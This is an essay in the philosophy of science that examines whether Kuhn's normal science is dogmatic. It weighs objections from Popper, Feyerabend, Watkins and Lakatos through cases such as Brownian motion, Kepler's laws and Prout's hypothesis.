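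He adds that dogmatic scientists would be hard to fit into the rest of Kuhn's theory. If they would not consider giving up a paradigm, why would they ever change to a new one, or work so hard on the old one's unsolved problems? Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars would appear to shift slightly as the Earth goes round the Sun, and astronomers looked for this shift until they found it in 1838, 295 years after he published. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s and searched for it until 2012.

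Schindler's examples are weaker than his main argument. Someone who is certain that a particle exists may search for it as eagerly as someone who has doubts. Whether that person is dogmatic depends on how they would have responded if the search had finally failed. A change of paradigm also doesn't show that every scientist was open to it, since chemistry changed even though Priestley never gave up phlogiston.

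The main argument also has a gap, because a theory can have excellent support while a particular scientist believes it for some other reason. Kuhn wrote in *Structure* that students believe what they learn because they trust "teacher and text, not because of evidence". Schindler replies that this sentence is about students, who can judge the theory for themselves once they have learned enough, and that strong influence is not the same as indoctrination. This is plausible, but nobody asks young scientists to evaluate the paradigm once they are able to, and Kuhn never described a stage at which they go back and weigh the evidence for what they accepted as students.

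One piece of evidence against Schindler is that *Structure* describes working scientists as "often intolerant" of new theories that other people invent. Schindler answers that a proposal with little evidence behind it will naturally seem far-fetched to people whose own theory works. He cites Kuhn's comparison with manufacturing, in which "retooling is an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it". The comparison explains why scientists seldom invent alternatives but not why they are intolerant of other people's, since a manufacturer who doesn't want to retool can still let a competitor try.

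Kuhn's claim that a field becomes a science by abandoning critical discourse is also about practice. Schindler thinks Kuhn put it this way to sharpen the contrast with Popper, and that it does not express what he meant. A better defence is that Kuhn was discussing debates over fundamentals, like those among Greek philosophers, when he made the claim in *Logic of Discovery or Psychology of Research?*, the paper he read in London in 1965. Scientists can give up such debates and still criticise a colleague's measurements severely.

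Schindler says he knows of no other place where Kuhn described normal science in this way, but there is one. In *Reflections on My Critics*, Kuhn wrote that members of a mature science, by which he plainly meant researchers and not students, can usually "take current theory for granted, exploiting rather than criticizing it". He thought this was why they can study nature in such depth.

The same essay contains strong support for Schindler. Kuhn wrote that all scientists must learn "to be alert for and responsible to theory-breakdown". They need not decide in advance how much trouble they will tolerate, but they must be sure they have a limit and know of some kinds of discrepancy that would push them towards it. A person who meets this condition is not dogmatic in the strict sense, because they treat the theory as open to rejection.

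These passages suggest that Kuhn's scientists are uncritical of their paradigm most of the time but are able to criticise it. Schindler reserves "uncritical" for people who are unwilling or unable to criticise even when they should, and in that sense he is right about Kuhn's considered view. Wray's description fits how scientists come to hold a theory better than how they respond when it breaks down. Wray wrote elsewhere in 2021 that Popper had grossly misrepresented Kuhn by portraying the normal scientist as unreflective and dogmatic.

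### The word Kuhn withdrew

Kuhn called normal science dogmatic once, in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research". He noted that preconception and resistance to new ideas are common in mature sciences, and he called the features of research behind them the dogmatism of mature science. Even if he meant only deep commitment, as Schindler thinks, he used the word in his title and applied it to research as well as to education.

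Kuhn soon regretted it. Schindler, drawing on the historian George Reisch's work in Kuhn's archive, reports that Kuhn explicitly forbade anyone to reprint the paper. Kuhn also objected when the organisers of the 1965 London colloquium called his session "Dogma and Revolution in the History of Science". He wrote to Lakatos on 23 June, and to Popper a week later, asking them to change the title to "Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge". About two weeks before the session, he told Popper that the change was essential and a condition of his taking part. The book that came out of the colloquium has the same title, which sounds like Popper's although Kuhn had insisted on it.

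Kuhn wrote *Structure* before the Oxford paper, so the word's absence from the book cannot show that he regretted using it. Schindler also cites that absence as a sign of regret. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin had made a similar assumption in 1965, when he said that Kuhn dropped the word between the paper and the book, and Kuhn corrected him in *Reflections on My Critics*. Kuhn had described normal science in the book without calling it dogmatic, then used the word at Oxford, and later tried to withdraw it.

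This order partly supports Schindler, because it suggests that Kuhn did not need the idea of dogma to develop his theory. But it also means that Kuhn chose "dogma" when he wanted a short name for something he had just described at length. Reisch thinks that other expressions in *Structure* serve the same purpose, such as "commitment", "rigid" and "relatively inflexible box". The bans and letters show that Kuhn disliked the label and what people made of it, but not that he had changed his mind about how scientists behave. His writings of 1965 and 1969 suggest that he had not changed it much.

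### Authority of a theory, authority of a person

Toulmin thought the word "dogma" had been a rhetorical exaggeration from the start. He suggested that saying all normal science rests on dogma was like saying that we are all mad really. Such a remark can make a point on a particular occasion, but it fails under closer examination. In *Does the Distinction between Normal and Revolutionary Science Hold Water?* (1970), he argued that Kuhn had conflated two kinds of authority, and he used two books by Newton to distinguish them.

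The *Principia* gave physicists a set of concepts that determined which questions made sense and what would count as an answer. Toulmin called this intellectual authority. Between 1700 and 1880 physicists had good reason to start from Newton's mechanics, and this was not dogmatic, because they were always free to challenge it. Newton's *Opticks* had what Toulmin called magisterial authority. Lesser scientists took Newton as their master and limited themselves to the hypotheses he seemed to favour. Toulmin thought the word "dogma" was appropriate only when these scientists kept the particle theory of light out of respect for Newton, after others had developed alternatives with as much experimental support.

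The distinction between intellectual and magisterial authority is useful because it lets us judge whether a physicist is dogmatic by the reasons they would give for a theory, rather than by their temperament. A physicist who says "It predicts the tides" is appealing to what the theory can do, while one who says "Newton held it" is appealing to a person. The distinction also explains why Schindler and his opponents can both find evidence in Kuhn. *Structure* describes intellectual authority when it discusses Franklin's theory of electricity or the success of Newton's mechanics, but its account of training describes something closer to magisterial authority.

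Students who trust a textbook often do not know who wrote it and have not examined the evidence themselves, so their trust is neither deference to a great individual nor direct reliance on evidence. It is reasonable if the scientists behind the textbook have examined the evidence and would revise the book if that evidence changed. Whether a field's commitment to a theory is dogmatic may therefore depend less on what each member thinks than on whether anyone still checks the evidence.

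### How small is the gap?

Kuhn came to think that, on normal science, there was "not a great deal to choose between" him and Popper. He wrote in 1969 that scientists in a developed field need not look for occasions to criticise their theory, and that most of them should not. When they do come across one, they should first respond with "a decent restraint". Popper also saw the need to defend a theory when someone first attacks it, but put more emphasis on searching for its weak points. Kuhn described their disagreement as one about strategy. He said Popper wanted scientists to be critics and inventors of rival theories at all times, while he himself wanted them to save this for special occasions.

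They also shared some views on tradition. Kuhn noted that Popper had called tradition by far the most important source of knowledge, apart from inborn knowledge. Popper had also written in 1948 that people never free themselves entirely from tradition, but only exchange one tradition for another.

John Worrall, in *Normal Science and Dogmatism, Paradigms and Progress* (2003), contrasts Kuhn's official line, that his differences with Popper were "comparatively secondary", with their debate, where the differences turned out to be sharp and apparently rather deep. He thinks Popper conceded the existence of normal science only reluctantly, like an infatuated lover admitting a flaw in his beloved. Popper was more generous on at least one occasion. In a remark that Schindler quotes, he called normal science Kuhn's main discovery, very important and very new, and said that he had certainly not seen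 it.

Kuhn's position in 1965 was less conciliatory than Worrall's summary implies. Kuhn called only two issues "comparatively secondary": his emphasis on deep commitment to tradition and his dislike of the term "falsification". He thought the deeper difference was hidden where he and Popper seemed to agree. They knew the same facts about science and often gave the same answers to questions about it, but they saw different things in them, as two people may see a duck and a rabbit in the same drawing.

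One of Kuhn's examples was the word "mistake". Popper (1962) says in *Conjectures and Refutations* that all the essays in the book are variations on the thesis that we can learn from our mistakes, and that refuting a theory always brings us nearer to the truth. Kuhn found this an odd way to talk about theories. An ordinary mistake happens at a particular time, when somebody breaks a rule, such as adding three and three and getting five. Nobody broke a rule in arriving at Ptolemy's astronomy. Kuhn thought it had been sound knowledge until it ran into problems that astronomers could not solve with it. Popper replied that Kuhn's dislike of the word was merely part of his relativism.

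Because of this difference, the two men defended theories for different purposes. Popper expected every theory to fail eventually, and wanted scientists to defend it long enough to learn from the failure. Kuhn also expected paradigms to fail in the end, but he did not think scientists should organise their work around that prospect. Schindler quotes Worrall's remark that Popper never fully absorbed the simple lessons of Duhem, which points to a related disagreement about who has to prove what when a prediction fails. Popper counted the failure as a refutation unless someone found a good way round it, whereas Kuhn counted it as a puzzle unless the field's best people kept failing to solve it.

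Popper also thought they differed over belief. Struan Jacobs and Mullins, in *Michael Polanyi and Karl Popper*, quote him as writing in 1982 that Kuhn seemed to have caught from Polanyi the idea that scientists must have faith in the theories they propose. Popper answered that Bohr in 1913 and Einstein in 1916 had known that better theories would sooner or later replace their own. Kuhn did write in *Structure* that scientists who adopt a new paradigm early must do so on faith, but he meant faith that it would solve problems in the future. A scientist can have that faith and still expect the theory to be replaced one day, so this difference is smaller than Popper believed.

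Neither man could say when scientists should stop defending a theory. Watkins thought Popper had the advantage here, because the idea of a testable theory was fairly sharp, while Kuhn's idea that a paradigm no longer adequately supports puzzle-solving was vague. Kuhn admitted the vagueness but replied that Popper shared it. It may be clear that some possible observation would contradict a theory, but much less clear whether a particular experiment has refuted it. Deciding that takes the same judgement as deciding whether an anomaly is serious. Kuhn was right about this, and it narrows the gap between the two men, because both left the hardest decision to the scientists.

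Kuhn and Popper also differ little over much experimental work. Both would have supported the Fermilab physicists who measured the muon's magnetism. The physicists were improving the fit between theory and observation, which is normal science by Kuhn's definition, and they were putting the standard model through a severe test, as Popper recommended.

Kuhn's and Popper's advice differs when a theory is working well and someone wants to invent a rival anyway. David Bohm did this in 1952, when he published an alternative to the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics. Kuhn thought Bohm was almost certain to fail unless someone connected his discontent to a concrete technical puzzle. Popper would have encouraged him. Physicists mostly ignored Bohm, but the Northern Irish physicist John Bell noticed that in Bohm's theory a measurement in one place could instantly affect a particle somewhere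 else. Bell asked whether every theory of this type must have that feature. In 1964 he proved that any theory without such influences must obey certain limits, and quantum mechanics predicts that some measurements will exceed them.

From 1972 onwards experimenters tested this, and most of their results agreed with quantum mechanics, the ruling theory. Physicists had still learned something important about the theory that they had not looked for while working on its ordinary puzzles. Kuhn could point out that the work became influential only after Bell turned a philosophical complaint into something measurable. But no anomaly had prompted the work. If everyone had waited for trouble before looking at alternatives, as Kuhn advised most scientists to do, nobody would have had Bohm's theory to examine.

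In the case of Mercury's orbit, by contrast, Popper's advice would probably have made little difference, because physicists who started work on rivals to Newton's theory in 1859 would have lacked most of what Einstein used, including special relativity. The disagreement over strategy therefore matters most in fields where scientists already have the means to develop a serious alternative and lack only a reason or permission to try.

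## Can a field with one ruling theory see its faults and replace it?

Kuhn advised most scientists to leave rival theories alone until their own theory ran into serious trouble. This advice is safe only if scientists with a single theory can recognise the trouble and then produce a replacement. Feyerabend doubted that they can always recognise it, and Watkins argued that scientists of the kind Kuhn described could never produce the replacement.

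### Feyerabend on tenacity and proliferation

Feyerabend accepted more of Kuhn's view than his jokes about organised crime suggest. In "Consolations for the Specialist" he defended a principle of tenacity, under which scientists pick the most promising theory and keep it even when it faces considerable difficulties. His reasons overlap with Kuhn's, and he added his own examples. Physicists needed about 25 years to account for the discrepant results D. C. Miller got when he repeated a famous search for the Earth's motion through the ether. The sciences on which a test relies may also lag behind the theory, as when astronomers began to use telescopes without a good account of how people see through them.

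If scientists may keep a theory in the face of contrary facts, facts alone can never oblige them to drop it. Feyerabend thought a rival theory could, if it made the old theory's difficulties stand out and also promised to solve them. The rival would then be the more promising of the two, so the principle that required scientists to keep the old theory would now require them to switch. Feyerabend concluded that anyone who wants theories to change must also adopt a principle of proliferation, which calls for developing alternatives even while the accepted theory is doing well.

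He thought Kuhn's own claims supported developing rival theories right away. Kuhn held that every paradigm has anomalies at all times, that scientists do not reject a paradigm without a replacement, and that rival theories magnify anomalies.

Kuhn could answer that scientists need a rival theory before they abandon the old one, but can start looking for a rival when anomalies appear. This answer fails if scientists working within the theory cannot detect its anomalies. Feyerabend claimed that some anomalies stay hidden until scientists examine the situation with a competing theory. Gillies (2023), in *Feyerabend's Criticisms of Kuhn*, explains that the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene named this claim the anomaly importation thesis.

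### Brownian motion

Feyerabend took his main example from a book by the physicist David Bohm. He used it at least eleven times, according to a count that Gillies cites, without telling the history in detail.

In 1828 the Scottish botanist Robert Brown published his observations of tiny particles in water that never stopped jiggling. Their motion bears on the second law of thermodynamics, one version of which states that no process can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn it into work with no other effect. A ship cannot run its engines just by cooling the sea. Friction should bring a particle in still water to rest almost at once. If the particle keeps moving, and sometimes climbs against gravity, with only the heat of the water to drive it, then it is turning that heat into work on a small scale, which this version of the law forbids.

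Nobody could prove this by direct measurement. An experimenter would have had to follow the particle exactly, calculate the energy it gained and used to overcome friction, and show that the water had lost the same amount of heat. If a particle took its average energy of motion from a cubic micrometre of water, the water would cool by one or two billionths of a degree. Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, quote the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski, who wrote in 1912 that confirming such energy changes by measuring heat was "totally hopeless".

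The particle's path was no easier to measure. A sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across moves through water at several millimetres a second, but it changes direction so often that after one second it is typically only about a thousandth of a millimetre from where it started. Dividing that distance by the time gives a speed thousands of times too low.

In 1905 Einstein found a way round both measurements. He used the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules. If molecules constantly strike a suspended particle from all sides, the average square of its displacement in one direction is

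⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN),

where t is the time, T the absolute temperature, η the viscosity of the liquid, a the particle's radius, R the gas constant, and N the number of molecules in a mole. An experimenter only has to mark the particle's position at regular intervals. The typical displacement grows with the square root of the time, so a particle goes twice as far in four seconds as in one. For a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, Einstein predicted about 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre in a second and 6 in a minute.

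Einstein wrote that if experimenters observed this motion, classical thermodynamics would no longer apply "with precision" to bodies large enough to see in a microscope. He added that if the prediction failed, that would count heavily against the kinetic theory. Between 1908 and 1911 the French physicist Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction. Even Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist who had led the opposition to atoms, came to accept that the classical theory held only within limits. Physicists kept the second law for large systems, in which chance fluctuations are usually too small to matter.

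Feyerabend stressed that people had watched particles in Brownian motion for about eighty years but had lacked a theory that explained what to measure and why it mattered. Einstein later recalled that he had predicted the motion without knowing that observations of it were "already long familiar".

The two theories also used some of the same words differently. In the kinetic theory a single molecule bouncing around a container can have a temperature, which makes no sense in classical thermodynamics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* explains that he used Brownian motion as a model of how scientists can test incommensurable theories against each other, by seeing which one makes successful new predictions. Ostwald's change of mind suggests that this can work, because he did not need to share the atomists' concepts to see that their prediction had succeeded.

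### Was the rival necessary?

Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, argues that physicists needed no alternative theory to show that Brownian motion refutes thermodynamics, and did not think at the time that they needed one. He relies on the work of the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy, who in 1888 varied the outside influences that might have been stirring the particles and found that none affected their motion. Gouy concluded that the particles keep moving even in a closed system, which contradicts the second law. Laymon accepts that a successful rival theory can add support to the descriptions used in such a refutation.

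Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, defends Feyerabend, arguing that Gouy could exclude only the causes he had thought of, and that an unknown source of energy might have been driving the particles. Sirtes and Oberheim point out that this was a real possibility, since Röntgen discovered X-rays seven years after Gouy reached his conclusion. They add that Gouy was a fervent atomist and convinced only people who already believed in atoms. The most widely accepted explanation was still Sigmund Exner's, that small currents in the liquid pushed the particles. In 1904 the mathematician Henri Poincaré described Gouy's results and said that nothing yet proved that the principles of thermodynamics would not survive intact.

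Gouy's belief in atoms may explain why he drew his conclusion so confidently, but people who did not believe in atoms could repeat his experiments. His evidence was incomplete because he could not exclude every other cause. Perrin's was incomplete too, since an unknown source of energy might by coincidence have produced the displacements that Einstein predicted. Their evidence differs in degree, and a calculation like Dorling's gives a rough estimate of how much.

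Suppose a physicist gives the strict second law a probability of 0.95. Gouy then rules out nine-tenths of the outside causes that the physicist thinks possible, so the continued motion has a probability of 0.1 if the law holds. If the particles can draw on the heat of the water, by whatever mechanism, the motion has a probability of 1. The probability of the law falls to 0.66, which would leave the physicist about as undecided as Poincaré.

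Now Perrin finds the displacements that Einstein predicted. An unknown outside cause could have produced many other displacements, so the physicist gives this result a probability of 0.01 if the law holds and 0.9 if it does not. The probability of the law falls from 0.66 to 0.02. In this invented example, most of the fall comes from confirming the rival theory's prediction, but the physicist already had some reason to doubt the law. Couvalis is therefore too strict in holding that nobody could have refuted the law without confirming a rival's predictions, unless refuting it requires something close to proof. Feyerabend is still right about the more modest point that a rival can turn a neglected curiosity into strong evidence.

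Sirtes and Oberheim think a single case of this kind shows that Kuhn's account is wrong. It does refute the claim that scientists always discover important anomalies by failing to solve puzzles within their own paradigm. But Kuhn also claimed that normal science exposes anomalies better than any other kind of research, and one case cannot settle that comparison.

The history of the kinetic theory also gives less support to the constant invention of theories than Feyerabend wanted. Maxwell and Boltzmann developed the theory to explain the behaviour of gases, and Boltzmann hoped to derive the second law of thermodynamics from it. They were solving puzzles within their own tradition. The case favours a science with more than one tradition, but it does not show that each scientist should keep inventing new theories.

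Feyerabend set few limits on which alternatives deserve attention. According to *Feyerabend's Theoretical Pluralism* (2021), he thought even apparently false and unsuccessful theories can help scientists evaluate the theory they accept. This may be true, but it gives scientists no way to choose among the many alternatives they could spend their time on.

Gillies thinks Feyerabend's strongest argument concerns politics. Suppose three theories have about equal support, but the followers of one control the jobs, journals and grants. After some years nearly everyone works on that theory, and the field looks like normal science. Gillies mentions two cases in which outside powers imposed such a consensus. Seventeenth-century Jesuit astronomers worked within Ptolemy's system, and Soviet biologists under Stalin had to follow Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

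Kuhn did not want a consensus of this kind. He wrote that scientists who abandon their shared values destroy their science, and cited Lysenko as evidence. But scientists trained in such a field may find it hard to tell how the consensus came about. If they need a developed rival to see some of the ruling theory's faults, then without one they will also be unable to find out that the wrong theory won.

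### Kepler's laws before Newton

Gillies reports an argument by the philosopher Karim Bschir that Feyerabend's thesis grew out of a paper Popper published in 1957. Popper had observed that Newton's theory corrects Kepler's laws of planetary motion as well as explaining them. Kepler's third law states that if a is a planet's average distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to go round, a³/P² is the same for every planet. Newton's theory implies instead that

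a³/P² = G(M + m)/4π²,

where M is the mass of the Sun and m the mass of the planet. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its ratio is about 0.1 per cent larger than that of a very light planet. It completes its twelve-year orbit about two days sooner than a very light planet would at the same distance. Kepler's law does not mention mass, so astronomers who knew only Kepler's law had no reason to look for this difference.

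Watkins used the same episode against Kuhn's claim that scientists replace a theory only after it no longer supports puzzle-solving adequately. He admitted that astronomers before Newton had not solved the puzzle of why Saturn strayed from its expected path whenever Jupiter passed it. But Kuhn thought every paradigm has unsolved puzzles, so this one could hardly count as a breakdown. Newton did not think Kepler had failed either. He stated Kepler's first two laws in the *Principia* without correcting them, and Edmond Halley wrote in a review that the book demonstrated the truth of Kepler's hypothesis. Watkins concluded that scientists can overthrow a successful theory by freely developing another one, with little pressure from observation.

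Kuhn replied that the change may not have been a revolution for astronomers. Most of them already explained the shape of the orbits by mechanical causes, so they could accept small departures from an ellipse by adjusting the mechanism. He admitted he lacked the evidence to be certain. He thought the crisis was in mechanics, and that the corrections to Kepler were a by-product of Newton's work there.

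This argument defends Kuhn's claim that crises precede revolutions, but it concedes something to Feyerabend. Astronomers learned what was wrong with Kepler's laws from a theory that Newton had built to solve problems in another field. They could see that Saturn departed from Kepler's laws before they had Newton's theory, but without it they could not have known that the planets' attraction to one another must make every planet depart slightly from those laws.

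### Where does a new paradigm come from?

Feyerabend asked where competing theories come from if normal science permits only one. Watkins turned this question into an argument about the first scientist to adopt a new paradigm, who cannot have learned it from anyone else. He took his premises from *Structure*, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A scientist who works under one paradigm cannot seriously consider a rival.
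2. A scientist gives up a paradigm only by adopting another, with little or no gap between them.
3. The new paradigm contradicts the old one.
4. Therefore a scientist must change paradigms quickly, and cannot move from one to the other a step at a time.
5. The first scientist to change must also invent the new paradigm, and cannot have been developing it while still working under the old one.
6. Therefore this scientist must invent the new paradigm more or less at once.
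7. But a major new theory takes years to build.
8. Therefore at least one of the first three premises is false.

Kuhn had come close to accepting the sixth step. He wrote that a new paradigm "emerges all at once, sometimes in the middle of the night". Watkins doubted that even a genius could do so much in a night. He gave Newton's inverse-square law as a counterexample. Duhem had shown that it developed slowly from Aristotle's belief that heavy things naturally move towards the Earth's centre, through the work of Copernicus, Kepler and Hooke.

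Watkins kept the third premise, because Popper also wanted new theories to contradict old ones. He dropped Kuhn's further claim that the theories are often incommensurable, arguing that theories with no common measure cannot contradict each other. That left the first two premises. Watkins concluded that some scientists must think heretically for a long time before a paradigm changes, so a scientific community cannot be the closed society he thought Kuhn described.

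The argument has a gap at the sixth step. Kuhn had said that a new paradigm may first emerge as only a hint, which the scientist works out later. Watkins answered that a few fragmentary ideas would not be enough to turn someone against a well-developed paradigm. But Kuhn was describing a scientist already deep in a crisis, whose confidence in the old paradigm has weakened. The history of the inverse-square law doesn't close the gap, because people can develop part of a future theory without realising that it will conflict with the one they hold. Bohr, for example, was working on a routine puzzle when he began to depart from ordinary mechanics.

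Even so, a scientist with a hint still has to work it out, and may need the old theory in the meantime. The second premise is the easiest for Kuhn to give up, because his idea of a crisis already allows scientists to try alternatives before they settle on one. Physicists did this from 1922 to 1925, proposing wilder and wilder versions of the old quantum theory. Without the premise, Kuhn would lose little more than his comparison between a change of paradigm and a sudden switch in how someone sees a picture.

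This does not account for scientists who begin developing an alternative while their colleagues are content. Kuhn himself wrote in *Structure* that a new paradigm may appear in embryo before a crisis has gone far. To explain such cases he has to give up the first premise as well, and there is good historical evidence against it. Clairaut proposed changing Newton's law of gravity in the middle of what Gillies considers perhaps the most convincing period of normal science. Gillies, drawing on Lakatos, adds that Euler's essay for a prize offered by the Paris Academy in 1770 won by arguing that Newton's gravitation could not produce the Moon's long-term acceleration, which Laplace later seemed to have explained. Clairaut and Euler were among the leading experts on the theory they questioned.

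In his closing reply in the 1970 volume, Kuhn gave up the ruling theory's monopoly over the community as a whole. He wrote that scientists will often disagree about whether an anomaly is serious, and that this disagreement may be what saves their profession. He argued that most judgements that a theory has failed turn out to be wrong, so if everyone accepted them, nobody would be left to solve the anomaly. But if nobody took the risk of looking for an alternative, there would be no revolutions.

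This is a good answer to Watkins, but it weakens Kuhn's claim about commitment. If a field needs some people who doubt its theory, commitment to the theory cannot be a rule for everybody. A training that removed all doubt would also remove the people who make revolutions. Kuhn's remark that a field becomes a science by abandoning critical discourse can then describe only what most of its members do most of the time. He could have kept the stronger claim by giving up the third premise instead, but if new paradigms did not contradict old ones, there would be no revolutions in his sense.

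### Bohm and the technical puzzle

Kuhn and Feyerabend argued about Bohm's challenge to quantum theory. Feyerabend had developed much of his case for rival theories while discussing quantum physics with Bohm in the 1950s. He recalled that Kuhn had criticised Bohm for disturbing the uniformity of quantum theory, and he asked why Kuhn allowed Einstein to challenge accepted physics but not Bohm. He suspected that it was only because Einstein's theory was by then more firmly established.

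Kuhn answered that Feyerabend had misrepresented him, and that the charge was hard to reconcile with his own "record as a trouble maker". He said he shared Bohm's discontent and had objected only to Bohm's exclusive attention to it. He argued that in a developed science, technical puzzles usually provide the occasion for a revolution and often the materials for it. Einstein had connected his early dissatisfaction with quantum theory to a puzzle about fluctuations in radiation, but found no such puzzle after 1925. Kuhn could therefore distinguish between Einstein and Bohm without considering how well established the theory each criticized was.

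His advice to look for a technical puzzle is good, because a general complaint gives other physicists nothing to calculate or measure. But that doesn't mean critics should wait for routine research to supply the puzzle. In 1905 Einstein used the kinetic theory, not classical thermodynamics, to calculate a quantity that experimenters could measure in Brownian motion, which had been known for decades. Twelve years after Bohm published his theory, Bell found in it a question that experimenters could answer by measurement.

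## When does defending a theory become mere stubbornness?

A defender who can explain away every failure may get nowhere, and Watkins doubted that Kuhn could tell such a defender from a good scientist. In his 1965 reply he described a theologian who finds an apparent contradiction between two passages in the Bible. Doctrine guarantees that the Bible, properly understood, contains no contradictions, so the theologian must find a convincing way to reconcile them. Watkins thought this fitted Kuhn's description of normal science all too well. He also pointed to the religious vocabulary of *Structure*, in which students go through an initiation and scientists convert to a new paradigm on faith. He suspected that Kuhn valued normal science above extraordinary science because Kuhn saw a scientific crisis as a kind of schism.

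The comparison with theology needs an answer, though the guess about Kuhn's motives doesn't matter much. The first book of Samuel says that David killed Goliath, but a verse in the second book says that Elhanan did. Some commentators have proposed that Elhanan was another name for David. Others think a copyist garbled the verse, which originally said that Elhanan killed Goliath's brother, as Chronicles does. Either proposal removes the contradiction, but only the second can be checked, because an older manuscript might or might not contain the proposed wording. A theologian who accepts the doctrine can be satisfied with the first proposal, but a scientist who trusts that a puzzle has a solution should want the second kind, which can turn out to be wrong.

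### Why astrology had no puzzles

Astrology is a harder case than theology, because astrologers made predictions about the world. Popper excluded it from science, arguing that astrologers kept their prophecies vague enough to explain away any failure. Kuhn replied that even astrology's keenest supporters admitted that many predictions failed outright. They blamed the immense complexity of forecasting one person's life and errors in the tables of planetary positions. Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in these excuses, since doctors and weather forecasters explain their failures in much the same way.

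Kuhn compared astrology to the medicine of the time. Both were crafts whose practitioners had some rules of thumb, wanted better ones, and could hardly stop work until they got them. Astrologers lacked a way to learn from their failures. Their rival schools criticised one another bitterly, but mostly over whether a theory was plausible, and failed predictions played little part. Ptolemy, Tycho Brahe and Kepler practised both astrology and astronomy, so the difference between the two fields was not due to the character of their practitioners.

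Watkins was unconvinced. He had seen an earlier draft in which Kuhn declined to join Popper in calling astrology metaphysics, and he thought that drawing up a horoscope fitted Kuhn's idea of normal research well. The final version left him "boggling". He knew that scientists could treat a failed prediction as a puzzle and later come to see it as a refutation, but Kuhn now seemed to have found failures that were neither. These are simply failures whose causes nobody can trace.

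Kuhn's four conditions for a mature field, given earlier, exclude theology as well as astrology, because theology yields no concrete predictions about natural phenomena. Kuhn did not recommend normal science to either field. But he counted Ptolemy's astronomy as a science with a long puzzle-solving tradition, and no one could have used the four conditions to tell when its supporters should give it up.

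### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos tried to supply a rule for when defending a theory becomes stubbornness. He agreed with Kuhn that scientists rightly keep theories that have failed tests, but thought Kuhn had made the eventual change of theory look like a religious conversion. He wanted to give reasons both for keeping a theory and for replacing it.

Imre Lakatos began with a story about an imaginary planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. A physicist suggests that an unknown planet is pulling on it. When a new telescope fails to find one, the physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist suggests that a magnetic field has disturbed the satellite's instruments. Because of Duhem's problem, the physicist could go on like this forever without making a logical mistake.

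Lakatos concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a single theory is scientific. One should look at the series of versions that its supporters produce as they deal with its failures. He used these terms:

- A series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some new fact, meaning one that was unlikely or impossible according to what people believed before.
- It is empirically progressive if observers also confirm some of these predictions.
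- It is degenerating if it is not progressive in both ways.

The physicist's suggestions are theoretically progressive because each gave somebody something definite to look for. They become empirically progressive only if somebody finds one of those things. Le Verrier's proposal of Neptune was progressive in both senses, but his proposal of Vulcan was only theoretically progressive.

For Lakatos, a research programme is a series of versions of a theory that share a "hard core", which supporters have decided not to blame for failures. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Supporters may change the "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around the core, and they have a rough plan for improving it, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic.

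Newton's work on planetary motion shows why scientists can sensibly ignore many anomalies. In Lakatos's account, he first worked out the motion of one point-like planet around a fixed sun. This conflicted with his own third law, which requires the planet to pull on the sun too, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, treated them as balls instead of points, and allowed for their spin and their pull on one another. He knew the early versions were false and roughly how he would replace them, so an observation that contradicted one would have taught him little.

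Lakatos took an example of degeneration from the last years of Bohr's theory of the atom. Physicists had used it to predict the light given off by rotating molecules made of two atoms. The frequencies should have been proportional to

(m + 1)² − m² = 2m + 1,

where m is 0, 1, 2 and so on. This gives 1, 3, 5 and so on times a basic frequency, which was not what experimenters found. The theorists replaced m² by m(m + 1), so that the frequencies became proportional to

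(m + 1)(m + 2) − m(m + 1) = 2(m + 1),

or 2, 4, 6 and so on. This fitted the measurements, but Lakatos called it "sadly ad hoc", because nothing in Bohr's theory had suggested it.

The formula was also correct, since quantum mechanics, which soon replaced Bohr's theory, implies exactly the same one. So an ad hoc change can be true. Scientists who find themselves making one learn less about the formula than about the programme, which has stopped helping them find such formulas.

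### Prout's hypothesis

Lakatos's main example of justified persistence comes from chemistry. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed anonymously that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms. If so, the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole number, taking hydrogen as 1. But several measured weights were far from whole numbers. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who measured them with great care, got about 35.5 for chlorine.

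The measured atomic weight of chlorine contradicts Prout only if the chlorine was pure. Lakatos imagined a chemist who puts a gas through seventeen purifying procedures and then calls whatever remains pure chlorine. Even if the chemist carries out every step perfectly, he still relies on the theory that these steps are enough. Prout's supporters attacked that theory and tried to develop better methods of purification.

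The defenders of Prout's hypothesis did not win quickly. Stas concluded in 1860 that the hypothesis had no foundation. The Swiss chemist Jean Charles de Marignac accepted his measurements but replied that imperfect methods might explain why they differed from the predicted values. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were averages over atoms of different weights. He was right, but the methods he proposed for separating those atoms failed.

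The answer came after 1910 from Ernest Rutherford's school, especially the chemist Frederick Soddy. They found that atoms can behave identically in chemical reactions and still differ in weight. Such atoms are now called isotopes. About 76 per cent of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and 24 per cent a weight close to 37, so the average is

0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5.

Chemical purification could never have separated isotopes, however many steps the chemist added. Soddy joked that the great chemists of the nineteenth century had been measuring the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty. The joke is a little unfair, because in 1914 Theodore Richards, who had spent his career on such measurements, used them to show that lead from radioactive minerals was lighter than ordinary lead, which was strong evidence for isotopes.

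Lakatos wrote that there had never been any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He admitted that he had tidied up the history, since Prout denied that there were anomalies and gave chlorine a weight of exactly 36. Lakatos also made the programme's final victory sound more complete than it was. Prout was right that the atoms of different elements are built from common parts, but more than half the particles in a chlorine nucleus are neutrons, which he knew nothing about, and the lighter kind of chlorine atom weighs nearly 1 per cent less than 35 hydrogen atoms, because particles lose a little mass when they bind together.

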